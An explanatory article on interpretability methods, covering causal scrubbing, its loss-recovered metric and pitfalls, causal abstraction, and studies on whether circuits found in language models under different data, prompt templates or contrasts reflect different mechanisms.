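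The proportions survive because of how the algorithm draws equivalent inputs. Suppose it starts with a random input and redraws from that input's equivalence class. The probability of ending on a particular input x is

P(class of x) × P(x) / P(class of x) = P(x)

which is the same as before the redraw. If 60 per cent of the dataset's inputs start with a number above 3, then 60 per cent of the inputs to A will too. Relationships that the hypothesis mentions also survive. If the first two numbers tend to be large together, the results of A and B will still tend to agree when they reach D, because the algorithm matches both to the input it drew for D. Relationships that the hypothesis doesn't mention disappear, such as any link between the first and second numbers as A reads them.

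How much the resampling randomizes depends on how much information each node discards under the hypothesis. At one extreme, every node stores everything it receives. If no two inputs are alike, each is then equivalent only to itself, so the algorithm can't swap any activations and the hypothesis passes without explaining anything.

### Loss recovered

Redwood Research summarises the result as the percentage of loss recovered:

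loss recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − original loss)

The original loss is the loss of the unmodified network, and the scrubbed loss is the average loss after all the swaps. Researchers get the shuffled loss by pairing each output with the label of another input chosen at random. A score of 100 per cent means that the scrubbed loss equals the original loss, and a score of 0 means that it equals the shuffled loss. Scores can fall outside that range.

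The toy model with components A = 3N, B = 2T and C = N − T shows how the score behaves. (This A, B and C are not the ones that read three numbers.) Let N and T each be 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of each other. Take the model's own output as the correct label and squared error as the loss. The original loss is 0 and the shuffled loss is 8.5. Leaving one component out of the hypothesis, so that the algorithm resamples it, gives these results:

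| Component left out | Scrubbed loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 | 47% |
| B | 2 | 76% |
| C | 1 | 88% |

C's two effects cancelled in the signed average, but leaving C out lowers the score here because squared error compares each output with its own label. If the measure were the average output, all three hypotheses would score perfectly, because a resampled activation has the same average as the original and this model only adds its components together. The table also shows that a hypothesis can score fairly high despite a serious omission. A hypothesis without B recovers 76 per cent of the loss, even though B supplies two fifths of the output when N and T are both 1.

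### The parenthesis checker

Redwood Research tried the method on a transformer with three layers and two attention heads per layer. The model classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. A balanced string has equally many opening and closing parentheses, and never closes one that it hasn't opened. From earlier work, the team believed that two heads, 1.0 and 2.0, report whether the counts are equal and the string begins with an opening parenthesis. Head 2.1 seemed to report whether the nesting is valid at every position. (The number before the point is the layer, counting from zero.)

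| Hypothesis | Scrubbed loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The three heads report these checks | 0.30 | 93% |
| Also: heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their result from head 0.0 at the first parenthesis | 0.53 | 88% |
| Instead: head 2.1 combines a separate check at each position | 0.68 | 84% |
| All of these claims together | 1.22 | 72% |

The score falls as the claims become more detailed, because each added claim permits more swaps, which expose more of its errors. The claim about head 2.1 is especially hard to satisfy. That head should detect a failure at any position, and the algorithm can draw each of up to 40 positions from a different string. One position that wrongly triggers the head is enough to make the model answer "unbalanced". An early version of the claim recovered only 77 per cent, and a more accurate formula for the nesting check raised this to 84.

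The percentages look better than they should because the shuffled loss is so high, at 4.30. The model is almost always certain of its answers, and a confident wrong answer adds a lot to the loss. Only 26 per cent of the strings are balanced, so always giving a 26 per cent probability of "balanced", whatever the string, would produce a loss of about 0.57. By the formula, that recovers 87 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the full hypothesis. Members of the team later agreed that they should have reported this comparison. They still consider the result meaningful because scrubbing preserves the model's extreme confidence, and they expect that the scrubbed model would beat the constant guess if that confidence were reduced.

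Another comparison makes the 88 per cent result less convincing. On the paths where head 0.0 was supposed to matter, the team replaced the head's output with its output on a random string, and the score was still 84 per cent. So although head 0.0 is central to that hypothesis, getting its contribution right accounts for only about four of the 88 percentage points.

### Induction

A companion study, *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, applied the method to a language model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. Induction means continuing a repeated sequence, such as completing "Mrs. Durs" with "ley" when "Dursley" has already appeared in the text. On the usual account, a head in the first layer records the preceding token at each position. An induction head in the second layer then attends to an earlier position whose preceding token matches the current one, and copies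 the token at that position.

An attention head uses three kinds of information. The query represents what the current position is looking for, the keys represent what earlier positions have to offer, and the values are what the head copies. The usual account implies that queries and values depend only on the tokens themselves, and that keys depend only on the head that records previous tokens. The study tested these claims separately and then together, and revised them four times:

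| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Add all first-layer heads, with their attention averaged over texts | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leave four first-layer heads intact for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| For queries, treat three of those heads as attending only to the current token; return to the third row's keys | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

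Each of the three claims in the usual account scores at least 51 per cent alone, but together they recover only 35 per cent. Testing them only one at a time would have made the account look much better than it is. The last two rows show a trade-off between score and specificity. Leaving four heads intact gives the highest score but reveals little about what they do, while the final hypothesis is more specific and scores five points less.

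These percentages use a different baseline from those for the parenthesis checker. The model's loss was 0.160 and rose to 0.213 when the induction heads took their outputs from another text. The percentages are shares of this 0.053 gap, so 35 per cent recovered means a loss of about 0.194. A percentage of loss recovered is hard to interpret without knowing the baseline. For example, if the baseline were the loss with shuffled labels, and that loss were 5, the same 0.194 would count as 99 per cent recovered.

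The induction experiments also used a simpler procedure than the full algorithm. They swapped only the parts considered unimportant, and all the replacements in a run came from the same second text. Variengien used a similar set-up at Redwood Research to test the indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small, giving everything outside the circuit a sentence of the same form with random names. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, later called the results mediocre.

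### How a false hypothesis can pass

*Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* (2023) tested the method on small programs whose workings are known exactly. One program adds four numbers in a fixed order, and the study scored all 24 hypotheses about that order. The correct order had a loss of 0, compared with 68.2 for shuffled labels, and the loss was higher for orders that differed more from the correct one. The method can rank hypotheses sensibly, but it doesn't always reject false ones.

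Causal scrubbing can't distinguish two features that coincide throughout the dataset. Redwood Research's first description of heads 1.0 and 2.0 mentioned equal counts but left out the condition that the string begins with an opening parenthesis. It scored 88 per cent, which gave no sign that a condition was missing. Adding the condition raised the score to 93. If every string with equal counts had also begun with an opening parenthesis, both descriptions would have defined the same swaps and received the same score, however many samples were drawn.

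Testing some hypotheses requires swaps that the dataset can't supply. Suppose the hypothesis is that a component depends only on an athlete's name, and each name occurs in just one prompt. No other prompt has the same name, so the algorithm can't test whether the rest of the prompt matters.

A hypothesis can also pass the test if it describes the right function but the wrong procedure. *Practical pitfalls* gives the example of a program that compares two positive numbers, x and y, by comparing 1/x and 1/y. A hypothesis with a single node that compares x and y directly gets a perfect score, since the two comparisons always agree. This may be acceptable if only the result matters. Shlegeris replied that the problem shrinks as hypotheses become more detailed. For instance, if a hypothesis lays out the steps of one sorting method and the model uses another, the hypothesis should fail the test.

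More worrying are hypotheses that are wrong about the function itself. In another of the study's examples, a program adds up several numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1. The program has a bug that makes every answer too high by 2, so its mean absolute error is 2. A false hypothesis ignores the last number, which lets the algorithm resample it:

| What happens to the last number | How often | Error |
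|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 50% | 2 |
| 1 becomes −1 | 25% | 0 |
| −1 becomes 1 | 25% | 4 |

The swaps make some answers better and others worse by the same amount, so the average error is still 2 and the false hypothesis recovers 100 per cent of the loss. Comparing losses input by input would reveal this, and *Practical pitfalls* recommends doing so. A reply to the study defends the average, arguing that a network's outputs can contain random interference that no useful explanation should have to reproduce. A strict comparison of individual outputs would penalise an explanation for leaving out that interference.

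Leaving out a part that works against the behaviour can have a similar effect. Suppose a heuristic adds 4 to the score of the right answer on half of all prompts. An inhibitor halves that contribution whenever the heuristic is active, and does nothing otherwise. A third part adds 0.5 on every prompt. The inhibited heuristic contributes 1 on average, so the average score is 1.5. If a hypothesis mentions only the heuristic, scrubbing takes the inhibitor's activation from a random prompt. The inhibitor is then inactive half the time that the heuristic is active, which raises the heuristic's average contribution from 1 to 1.5. If the third part now favours the right and wrong answers equally often, it contributes nothing on average. The total is still 1.5, although the hypothesis leaves out two of the three parts. Redwood Research attributes failures like this to a correlation that the hypothesis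 omits, in this case between the heuristic and the inhibitor.

### A guessing game

The team also devised a game in which a false hypothesis makes a model look much better than it is. Each input consists of a number and a mode, EASY or HARD, with equal frequency. The model must give the last bit of the number's hash, a scrambled version of the number, or say "I don't know". It can't compute hashes, so any guess is right half the time. The scores are:

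| Mode | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASY | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| HARD | 10 | −20 | 0 |

A guess scores 0.5 on average in EASY mode and −5 in HARD mode. The best strategy is therefore to guess on EASY inputs and say "I don't know" on HARD ones, which scores 0.25 on average.

According to the false hypothesis, the model outputs its usual guess on EASY inputs and the correct answer on HARD ones. The algorithm replaces each input with a random one that has the same answer under the hypothesis. Suppose a HARD input has the correct answer 1. Half the time, its replacement is another HARD input with the answer 1, so the model outputs "I don't know" and scores 0. The other half, the replacement is an EASY input on which the model guesses 1, which is correct for the original input and scores 10. The average score on HARD inputs therefore rises from 0 to 5.

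On EASY inputs, half the replacements are HARD ones that produce "I don't know", so the average score falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Overall, the scrubbed model averages 2.625, more than ten times the original score. The network has learned nothing about hashes. The score rose because the algorithm used the correct answers to choose the replacement inputs.

A score this far above the original suggests that the hypothesis is wrong, because a correct hypothesis should leave the average unchanged. A leak like this is more dangerous if it offsets the damage from something else the hypothesis omits, because the score would then return to about 100 per cent. The team therefore proposed a further check, in which an opponent adds details to a hypothesis to see whether its score changes.

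### What the percentages mean

A few months after causal scrubbing was published, one author wrote that their biggest regret was thinking they knew how to interpret the scores. A score of 95 per cent would have inclined them to accept an explanation as basically correct. From the actual scores, some as low as 20 or 50 per cent, they could conclude only that the explanations were incomplete. The author found it plausible that such explanations were good enough for AI safety work, but also that they were practically useless. They suggested using the scores to search for explanations, then judging these by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the model.

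In a later review, Shlegeris still considered the metric by far the most reasonable one available. He argued that scoring a whole explanation with a single number requires making all the replacements at once. But he thought the work's main contribution was its negative results, which helped persuade Redwood Research to stop working on interpretability a few months later. He doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy size. If researchers can't produce such explanations, measuring faithfulness matters less, and they should instead test whether their methods help with practical tasks.

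One commenter pointed out that the method had been used more than Shlegeris suggested. Another asked whether he was also pessimistic about identifying a circuit's components without explaining what each one computes. A colleague answered that he probably meant only explanations that people can fully understand. An early reader worried that the test is too strict about what counts as a real circuit.

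A low causal scrubbing score is good evidence that a hypothesis is incomplete, since a true and complete one should score well under all the swaps, but it doesn't show how much the missing part matters. A high score is weaker evidence that the hypothesis is right, because features can coincide and errors can cancel. Shlegeris later regretted presenting the method as a test of hypotheses. He preferred to say that it computes one strong prediction of a hypothesis, which researchers can compare with what the network does.

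### Predicting changes instead

Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave the behaviour unchanged, while causal abstraction, a framework developed mainly by Atticus Geiger and colleagues at Stanford, also makes swaps that should change it. The basic operation in causal abstraction is activation patching, which its developers call an interchange intervention. For each patch, researchers make the corresponding change in the interpretation and check that it gives the same output as the patched model.

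In the example with three numbers, if the clean input is (1, 2, 7), the answer is "false" because neither of the first two numbers is above 3. If we patch A with its activation on (8, 0, 4), A's result in the interpretation changes from no to yes and the answer becomes "true", so the network's answer should change too. Causal scrubbing would never make this swap, because the two activations represent different results under the hypothesis.

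The extra swaps can separate features that coincide. Suppose that in every input the first two numbers are either both above 3 or both not, and that the network uses only B. The hypothesis that it uses both A and B will pass causal scrubbing, since every permitted swap preserves B's result. An interchange intervention on A can expose the mistake, because the hypothesis predicts that the network's answer will change, but it stays the same.

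However, this intervention gives D a combination that never occurs in the data, with a yes from A and a no from B. When a reader suggested adding swaps that ought to change the behaviour, a causal scrubbing co-author thought the idea might be good but raised this problem. A hypothesis that correctly describes the network's ordinary behaviour could fail because of such a combination. Whether that should count against the hypothesis depends on its purpose. Researchers can reasonably ignore these combinations if they want to explain performance on a particular dataset, but not if they need to know how the network will behave on new inputs.

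*Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) restates causal scrubbing within its own framework and classifies it as a form of ablation. Causal scrubbing intervenes on every connection in the network but not on the interpretation, which it uses only to decide which inputs are equivalent. It therefore doesn't test whether changing a step of the interpretation has the same effect as changing the matching component of the network.

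Interchange interventions can be less strict than causal scrubbing in some respects. Early versions changed one step of the interpretation at a time, so some false hypotheses passed, though later versions change several at once. Interchange interventions also normally work on the network as it is, whereas causal scrubbing unfolds it into a tree. Causal scrubbing can therefore give a component one input where it feeds the output directly and another where it acts through a later component. This can expose a false claim about one of those paths that patching the whole component would miss.

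## Do different contrasts reveal different mechanisms?

Two contrasts often yield different circuits, but this doesn't show that the model has two mechanisms, because different sets of edges can carry out the same computation. Suppose a model can do a task as long as edge K and at least one of edges P and Q work. A search for the smallest sufficient circuit will return either K and P or K and Q, and tiny differences in the data may decide which. The two circuits share only one of three edges, a Jaccard index of 0.33, yet each does the whole task on every input.

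Comparing lists of edges shows whether two contrasts give different circuits, but not whether those circuits perform different computations. To test that, a researcher has to run each circuit on inputs from the other contrast.

### How much do the circuits change?

Méloux and colleagues repeatedly searched for circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, changing the data each time. The tasks were indirect object identification, subject-verb agreement and naming a year later than a given one. They bootstrapped the original prompts, drawing from them with replacement so that some appeared more than once and others not at all. They also generated new datasets by the same rule and paraphrased the prompts.

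| Change to the data | Mean Jaccard index | Mean without subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 0.43 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.80 |

The last column, calculated from their results for each model and task, gives a fairer comparison because they didn't paraphrase the agreement prompts.

Rewording the prompts changed the circuits less than resampling the same prompts (bootstrapping) did. Méloux and colleagues infer that the general mechanism is fairly robust to wording, while the choice of individual edges is sensitive to sampling. But the methods may not have used the same prompts, since the study used both an existing dataset and a prompt generator for indirect object identification. In Llama-3.2-1B, the bootstrapped circuits for this task disagreed with the full model on 66 per cent of prompts, against about 15 per cent under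 the other two methods, and resampling alone is unlikely to cause such a large gap.

When circuits are small, a difference of only a few edges can also produce a low Jaccard index. On indirect object identification, the circuits in the instruction-tuned Llama model typically had about seven edges. If two seven-edge circuits share five edges and each has two the other lacks, their index is 5/9, or about 0.56. An average of 0.56 can therefore reflect differences this small.

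A small set of edges seems to recur across most circuits for the year task in GPT-2 small, and the others vary. Méloux and colleagues collected 330 of these circuits, varying the data and the search settings together. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit. Seven appeared in more than 80 per cent of the circuits, while about half of the 464 appeared in fewer than 10 per cent.

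Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its mean Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Of the eight combinations of model and task they report, only subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small passes, with every search returning the same circuit. They also warn that instability doesn't prove that no unique circuit exists. Some of it may come from small samples, and the gradient approximations they used to score edges also add noise.

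Those experiments varied the prompts but kept the kind of corruption fixed. Varying the strength of Gaussian noise also changed which circuits the search found. Weak and strong noise may engage different components, so the difference isn't necessarily a search error.

### Templates with almost nothing in common

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found much larger differences when they built a separate circuit for each prompt. They used 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts from different templates (fixed sentence patterns with slots for nouns and verbs). For each prompt, they scored every edge in GPT-2 small and kept the highest-scoring ones. They chose a circuit size at which the circuits' faithfulness differed from 1 by less than 0.2 on average.

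The templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Wu and colleagues also found that circuits depended on the template when they tested Pythia-160M, a small open language model, and when they tested the other two tasks that Méloux and colleagues used.

Wu and colleagues conclude that different templates activate different circuits, but their templates also differ in which word the contrast changes. Some change the first noun, as in "The book from the teachers" and "The books from the teachers". Others change the last word, as in "The books that the teacher" and "The books that the teachers". The model predicts the verb at the last word, so if that word changes, the information about singular or plural is already there. Attention heads have to carry this information forward to the last word if an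 earlier noun changes.

Patching can find the heads that carry information from earlier positions only if the two prompts differ before the last word. If only the last word differs, the model computes the same activations at every earlier position in both runs, so whatever a head copies from there is also the same. This could explain the two nearly separate groups of circuits, but that is an inference from the study's design, and the study didn't test it.

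A further experiment by Wu and colleagues fits that explanation. They compared templates in the small coding models from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* and in ordinary dense versions. In one task, every template made the same edit, changing an opening quotation mark from single to double or the reverse. When each circuit contained about 5 per cent of all edges, the average overlap between templates ranged from 0.21 to 0.38 depending on the model. The templates still produced different circuits, but these shared far more edges than two random circuits of that size, which would overlap by about 0.03. This evidence is only suggestive, because the models and tasks differ from those in the agreement experiment.

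Wu and colleagues tested the coding models for a different reason, to learn whether training with few nonzero weights forces a model to use one circuit for all templates. As the number of nonzero weights fell, overlap between templates rose, from 0.31 to 0.34 on the quotation task. But overlap between unrelated tasks rose by a similar amount, so the sparser models may just have been reusing the same parts for more purposes.

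### Does rewording a prompt matter?

The two studies seem to conflict. Wu and colleagues cite Méloux and colleagues as showing that paraphrasing can change a circuit dramatically, but paraphrased prompts gave the highest average overlap in the table above.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. The nearly disjoint circuits appeared on subject-verb agreement, the only task that Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase. Their agreement prompts all had the form "The worker" or "The workers", with no second noun that could be mistaken for the subject.

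Averaging probably accounts for more of it. Méloux and colleagues averaged each edge's score over a whole dataset before choosing a circuit. Suppose half the prompts in a dataset rely on one set of ten edges and the other half on a different ten. Single-prompt circuits from opposite halves have an overlap of 0. If we average the scores over an even mixture, all twenty edges tie, and a twenty-edge circuit contains all of them. A second dataset with the same mixture gives the same twenty edges, so the overlap between datasets is 1, even though the model is the same and neither measurement is wrong.

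This explanation would also reconcile the results on indirect object identification, where Wu and colleagues found that the template mattered and Méloux and colleagues found overlaps of 0.74 to 0.89 after paraphrasing. It works only if each paraphrased dataset contained a similar mixture of wordings. The studies also used different scoring methods and very different circuit sizes. Each circuit in the agreement experiment had hundreds of edges, while the Llama circuits had at most a few dozen.

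### Contrasts without patching

The contrast matters even to methods that find circuits without patching. Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, build circuits out of features in order to change a model's behaviour. They extract the features with sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. They link features in neighbouring layers if both are active on the same prompt and have similar directions in activation space. Each link then receives a score:

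score = (share of target prompts with the link) − (share of contrast prompts with the link)

Only links that score above a threshold stay in the circuit. To isolate anger, for example, joyful text was used as the contrast. A link that responds to any strong emotion might occur on 80 per cent of both angry and joyful prompts, so it would score 0 and drop out. If the contrast were neutral text and the link occurred on 10 per cent of those prompts, it would score 0.7 and stay.

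The circuit would change even with the same model and angry prompts. Neither version would be wrong, since one isolates what distinguishes anger from joy and the other includes what they share. Saadatinia and colleagues describe their links as approximations to causal influence, and their evidence that the features affect behaviour comes from steering the model with whole sets of them. A difference between two circuits built this way is therefore weaker evidence about mechanisms than a difference between two circuits found by patching.

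### Discovering under one contrast, testing under another

The cross-contrast transfer test compares circuits by their behavior rather than their edges. A researcher finds a circuit under each contrast family, then measures every circuit's faithfulness under every family. The results form a grid, with each circuit's score under its own family on the diagonal.

The toy model with components A = 3N, B = 2T and C = N − T gives the smallest possible grid. Setting N to 0 reveals A and C, and setting T to 0 reveals B and C.

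| Circuit | Faithfulness when N changes | Faithfulness when T changes |
|---|---|---|
| A and C, found by changing N | 1 | −1 |
| B and C, found by changing T | 0.25 | 1 |

Each circuit is perfect under its own contrast and poor under the other. But the model just adds up A, B and C, so the two contrasts have revealed different parts of one computation. The circuit with all three components scores 1 in both columns. Poor transfer therefore shows that each circuit lacks something the other contrast requires, not that the model has two self-contained mechanisms.

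Wu and colleagues report one real transfer of this kind. They found a circuit for each of two agreement prompts in GPT-2 small, then exchanged the circuits. The scores are the probability of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one:

| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senators like to watch television shows and | 0.353 | 0.336 | 0.257 |
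| The teachers the parent | 0.120 | 0.072 | −0.224 |

The circuit from the teachers prompt kept most of the behaviour on the senators prompt, but the circuit from the senators prompt made the model favour the wrong verb form on the teachers prompt. The two circuits had an overlap of 0.13. This failure also fits the explanation about where the number information is, because the senators contrast changed words near the start of the sentence and the teachers contrast changed the last word. This single pair of prompts shows that transfer can fail badly, but not how often it does.

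The possible results have more than one explanation each:

| Result | What it suggests | What could also cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Each circuit works under both contrasts | One computation, or routes that can replace each other | The evaluation leaves too much of the model intact |
| Each circuit works only under its own contrast | Different computations, or different parts of one | The circuits are incomplete |
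| One circuit works under both, the other only under its own | One computation includes the other | One circuit is simply larger |
| A circuit fails on fresh prompts from its own contrast | The search is unreliable | The search used too few prompts |

The last row provides the baseline. Searches on different samples from one contrast family will also give somewhat different results, so only a difference larger than that can be due to the contrast.

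### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Makou and colleagues ran the test on a large scale and included this baseline. In their copying task, the model receives five words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five words again, and it must predict the target. The corrupted input replaces the repeated words with random ones, which removes the clue to the target.

They varied how common the words were in the model's training data. Four conditions each used words from one frequency group, from rare to very common, and a fifth sampled words according to their natural frequency. They drew three datasets for each condition and found a circuit for each dataset in five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a total of 75 circuits. The search algorithm, ACDC, tests edges one at a time and removes each edge if resampling it barely changes the model's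 predictions.

Circuits for different word frequencies did differ, but so did circuits from separate samples at the same frequency:

| Model | Overlap, same frequency | Overlap, different frequencies | Accuracy, own frequency | Accuracy, other frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
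| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Word frequency has only a slight effect on which edges the algorithm picks. Rare-word and common-word circuits have an overlap of 0.366, compared with 0.385 for circuits that differ only in the sample used to find them. This gap is statistically reliable in all five models, but it is so small that the low overlap provides little evidence of separate mechanisms. The accuracy columns also show that each circuit works almost as well on other frequencies as on its own.

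These averages combine two directions of transfer, which gave different results. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rarer words reached 92 per cent accuracy on common words, while circuits found on common words reached 72 per cent on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the common-word circuits. On subject-verb agreement, where the rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, the common-word circuits transferred better in four of the five models.

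Makou and colleagues then sorted the edges by how many of the five conditions had selected them. The edges common to all five were not enough. On their own they reached 71 per cent of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and only 14 per cent in the largest. Relaxing the rule to edges found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. (The smallest model does the task poorly to begin with, so its figure is unreliable.)

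The clearest result came from the edges found in only one condition. Edges that looked specific to rare words, for example, were nearly as useful for common ones. Alone, the single-condition edges produced an accuracy of zero. Makou and colleagues added them to the edges common to all conditions and measured the improvement, both on the frequency where they had found them and on the others. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy rose by 75.6 points on the original frequency and by 73.3 points on the others. The second gain was 97 per cent of the first, a ratio they call transfer efficiency. It was 81 per cent in the smallest model and between 93 and 96 per cent in the rest. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points.

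Two circuits could transfer well on average and still succeed on different prompts. To check, Makou and colleagues compared which prompts each circuit answered correctly. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78 to 93 per cent of prompts, and pairs from different frequencies agreed slightly more often than pairs from the same frequency.

They also copied the model's full activation at the final position from a prompt at one frequency into a prompt at another. In the four larger models, the output switched to the other prompt's target at least 94 per cent of the time, and matching the frequencies made almost no difference. They report the result at the layer where the swap worked best, which was the last layer in three of the five models and a late one in the other two. The model has largely computed its answer by then, so the result is weak evidence about how it does so.

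A second set of 75 circuits, for subject-verb agreement, gave similar results. Transfer efficiency was between 94 and 99 per cent, and edges found in at least three conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

### Would the test have noticed two mechanisms?

Broad transfer is informative only if the test could also have shown a lack of transfer, so Makou and colleagues built a task with two mechanisms. A single cue at the start of the prompt determines which rule the model must follow. With one cue, the model must find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy the word that followed it, while with the other it must ignore the prompt and answer from a table it memorised in training.

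They trained ten small transformers on this task, and seven learned both rules. They first used ablation to check whether the rules relied on different parts of the model. In six of the seven, removing attention heads in the later layers damaged copying but not recall from the table, and removing MLPs there did the reverse. They then ran the same circuit search and transfer test on those six models.

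| Measure | Same rule, different samples | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between circuits | 0.789 | 0.211 |
| Accuracy after transfer | about 1.00 | 0.58 |

Unrelated circuits of those sizes would overlap by about 0.14. The accuracy measure compares the two rules' answers, so guessing would score about 0.5. Transfer efficiency was −6 per cent, so edges specific to one rule slightly hurt performance on the other. The test can clearly detect two mechanisms when they are this distinct.

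The results are less clear for smaller differences. On the copying task, the test had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a circuit's advantage on its own word frequency only if that advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, or about three to six of the 225 prompts in each test set. The test could easily miss a mechanism that mattered on one prompt in a hundred.

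The test did find that the added edges helped their own frequency by 1.6 to 2.9 points more than the others, a statistically significant difference in all five models. Makou and colleagues regard this as a side effect of resampling, because it disappeared under zero ablation and was not significant under mean ablation. Neither result strongly supports this explanation. Under zero ablation, the edges improved accuracy by less than half a point in the three largest models, so there was almost no effect to compare. Under mean ablation, the advantage in those models was larger, at about 5 to 7 points, but too variable to be significant. Makou and colleagues themselves point out, when discussing subject-verb agreement, that a result can be significant under one method and not another without the methods disagreeing. There may still be a small difference between common and rare words.

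The test can also miss differences finer than an edge. ACDC keeps or removes an edge at every position in the prompt at once. If the model used the same edge at different positions for rare and common words, the two circuits would look alike and would transfer. The same would happen if it used different features inside one component for the two kinds of word.

The evaluation method can also make an incomplete circuit seem to transfer. Some researchers keep all the outputs of any component with at least one edge in the circuit, which restores many edges the search rejected. When Makou and colleagues did this for the edges common to all five conditions, accuracy rose by 22 points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. They therefore recommend keeping only the selected edges.

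### A shared core with extra parts

One-way transfer can be informative when the inputs differ in difficulty. *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin et al., 2026) studied models that read proteins as sequences of amino acids. Many proteins contain a segment that occurs twice. If one amino acid in one copy is hidden, the model can recover it from the other copy.

Pomerants and colleagues compared three kinds of input: random sequences with an exact repeat, natural proteins with an exact repeat, and natural proteins with a repeat whose two copies had diverged in up to half their amino acids. To corrupt the input, they replaced every amino acid in the intact copy with its most likely evolutionary substitute. They then found circuits in the model ESM-3 for each kind of input, repeating the search five times on different samples.

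The three circuits overlapped substantially. Those for exact repeats needed about 14 per cent of the model's components to reach 85 per cent faithfulness, and the one for approximate repeats needed about 17 per cent. The approximate-repeat circuit contained most of the other two and worked at least as well as they did on exact repeats, but the exact-repeat circuits did not fully recover performance on approximate repeats. Pomerants and colleagues conclude that the model has a shared core and uses additional parts when the copies differ.

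The larger circuit would have some advantage in any case, as with the rare-word circuits. Overlap and transfer are also easier to achieve here than in the copying experiments, because these circuits consist of whole attention heads and MLP layers rather than individual edges, and include most of the MLP layers. Still, the extra parts have a plausible purpose, since an approximate match is harder to recognise than an exact one, and the model's accuracy falls from 99 to 79 per cent.

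### Why a circuit is rarely unique

The example with edges K, P and Q reproduces most of what Makou and colleagues observed. The circuits overlap by only a third, and the edge they share, K, isn't sufficient alone. P and Q do nothing without K, but adding either one to K restores the behaviour on every kind of input. If a search picks P or Q roughly at random in each of five conditions, one of them will appear in at least three. The edges found in most conditions will then be K and either P or Q, which are sufficient together.

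An algorithm that removes edges one at a time is bound to make arbitrary choices of this kind. At first it can remove either P or Q, because the other is enough on its own. Once it has removed P, Q becomes essential and stays. If it tests Q first, it removes Q and keeps P. Makou and colleagues found that edges specific to one condition tended to be marginal. When they ranked all the edges by a separate measure of importance, 59 to 84 per cent of the condition-specific edges ranked too low to be included in a circuit of the same size.

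The choice of algorithm changed the circuits more than word frequency did. Makou and colleagues repeated the search with the gradient-based method that Méloux and colleagues had studied. For the same data and circuit size, its circuits overlapped with ACDC's by 0.60 in the smallest model and 0.28 in the largest. In every model, this overlap was lower than the overlap between ACDC circuits for different word frequencies. However, in the four larger models, the gradient-based circuits of that size recovered only 2 to 15 per cent of the model's accuracy, so the low overlap there isn't evidence of two equally good circuits.

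Makou and colleagues distinguish three possible reasons why circuits vary. First, the search may be unstable, finding different circuits for different samples. Second, several small circuits may reproduce the same behaviour equally well, so that no single one is correct. Third, the model may contain independent routes to the same answer. They consider the first two well supported by their data and the third possible but unproven.

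Removing a circuit can help test for independent routes. If a model had two completely separate ways of copying, removing one circuit would leave the other working. When Makou and colleagues removed a circuit's edges and kept the rest, accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to less than half a per cent for the others. This is good evidence against a complete second route outside any of the circuits, but it doesn't rule out partial backups. If P and Q are alternatives that both depend on K, removing K and P stops the behaviour even though Q is intact. To find such backups, researchers would have to keep K and remove P and Q separately, then together.

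### One computation or many?

The best case for many mechanisms starts with the findings that the circuits for some agreement templates have almost no overlap and that the borrowed circuit favoured the wrong verb. Wu and colleagues argue that because a task can be worded in endless ways, finding a complete circuit for it may be impossible, and changing a model through a known circuit may have unexpected effects on new wordings. They suggest defining a task by the circuit it engages rather than by what people consider the same problem. Shared components also don't prove that two computations are the same. Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and colleagues on indirect object identification, in which the same attention head carried different signals under different prompt templates while keeping its general role.

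However, circuits can look very different even when nothing important has changed. In the largest model that Makou and colleagues tested, using a new sample of prompts with the same word frequency replaced more than 40% of a circuit's edges, yet circuits from different samples worked just as well on each other's prompts. Different contrasts can also pick out different parts of one process. Zhang and Nanda found S-Inhibition heads and Name Movers with different name swaps, but both belong to the same circuit, so counting them as two mechanisms would be a mistake.

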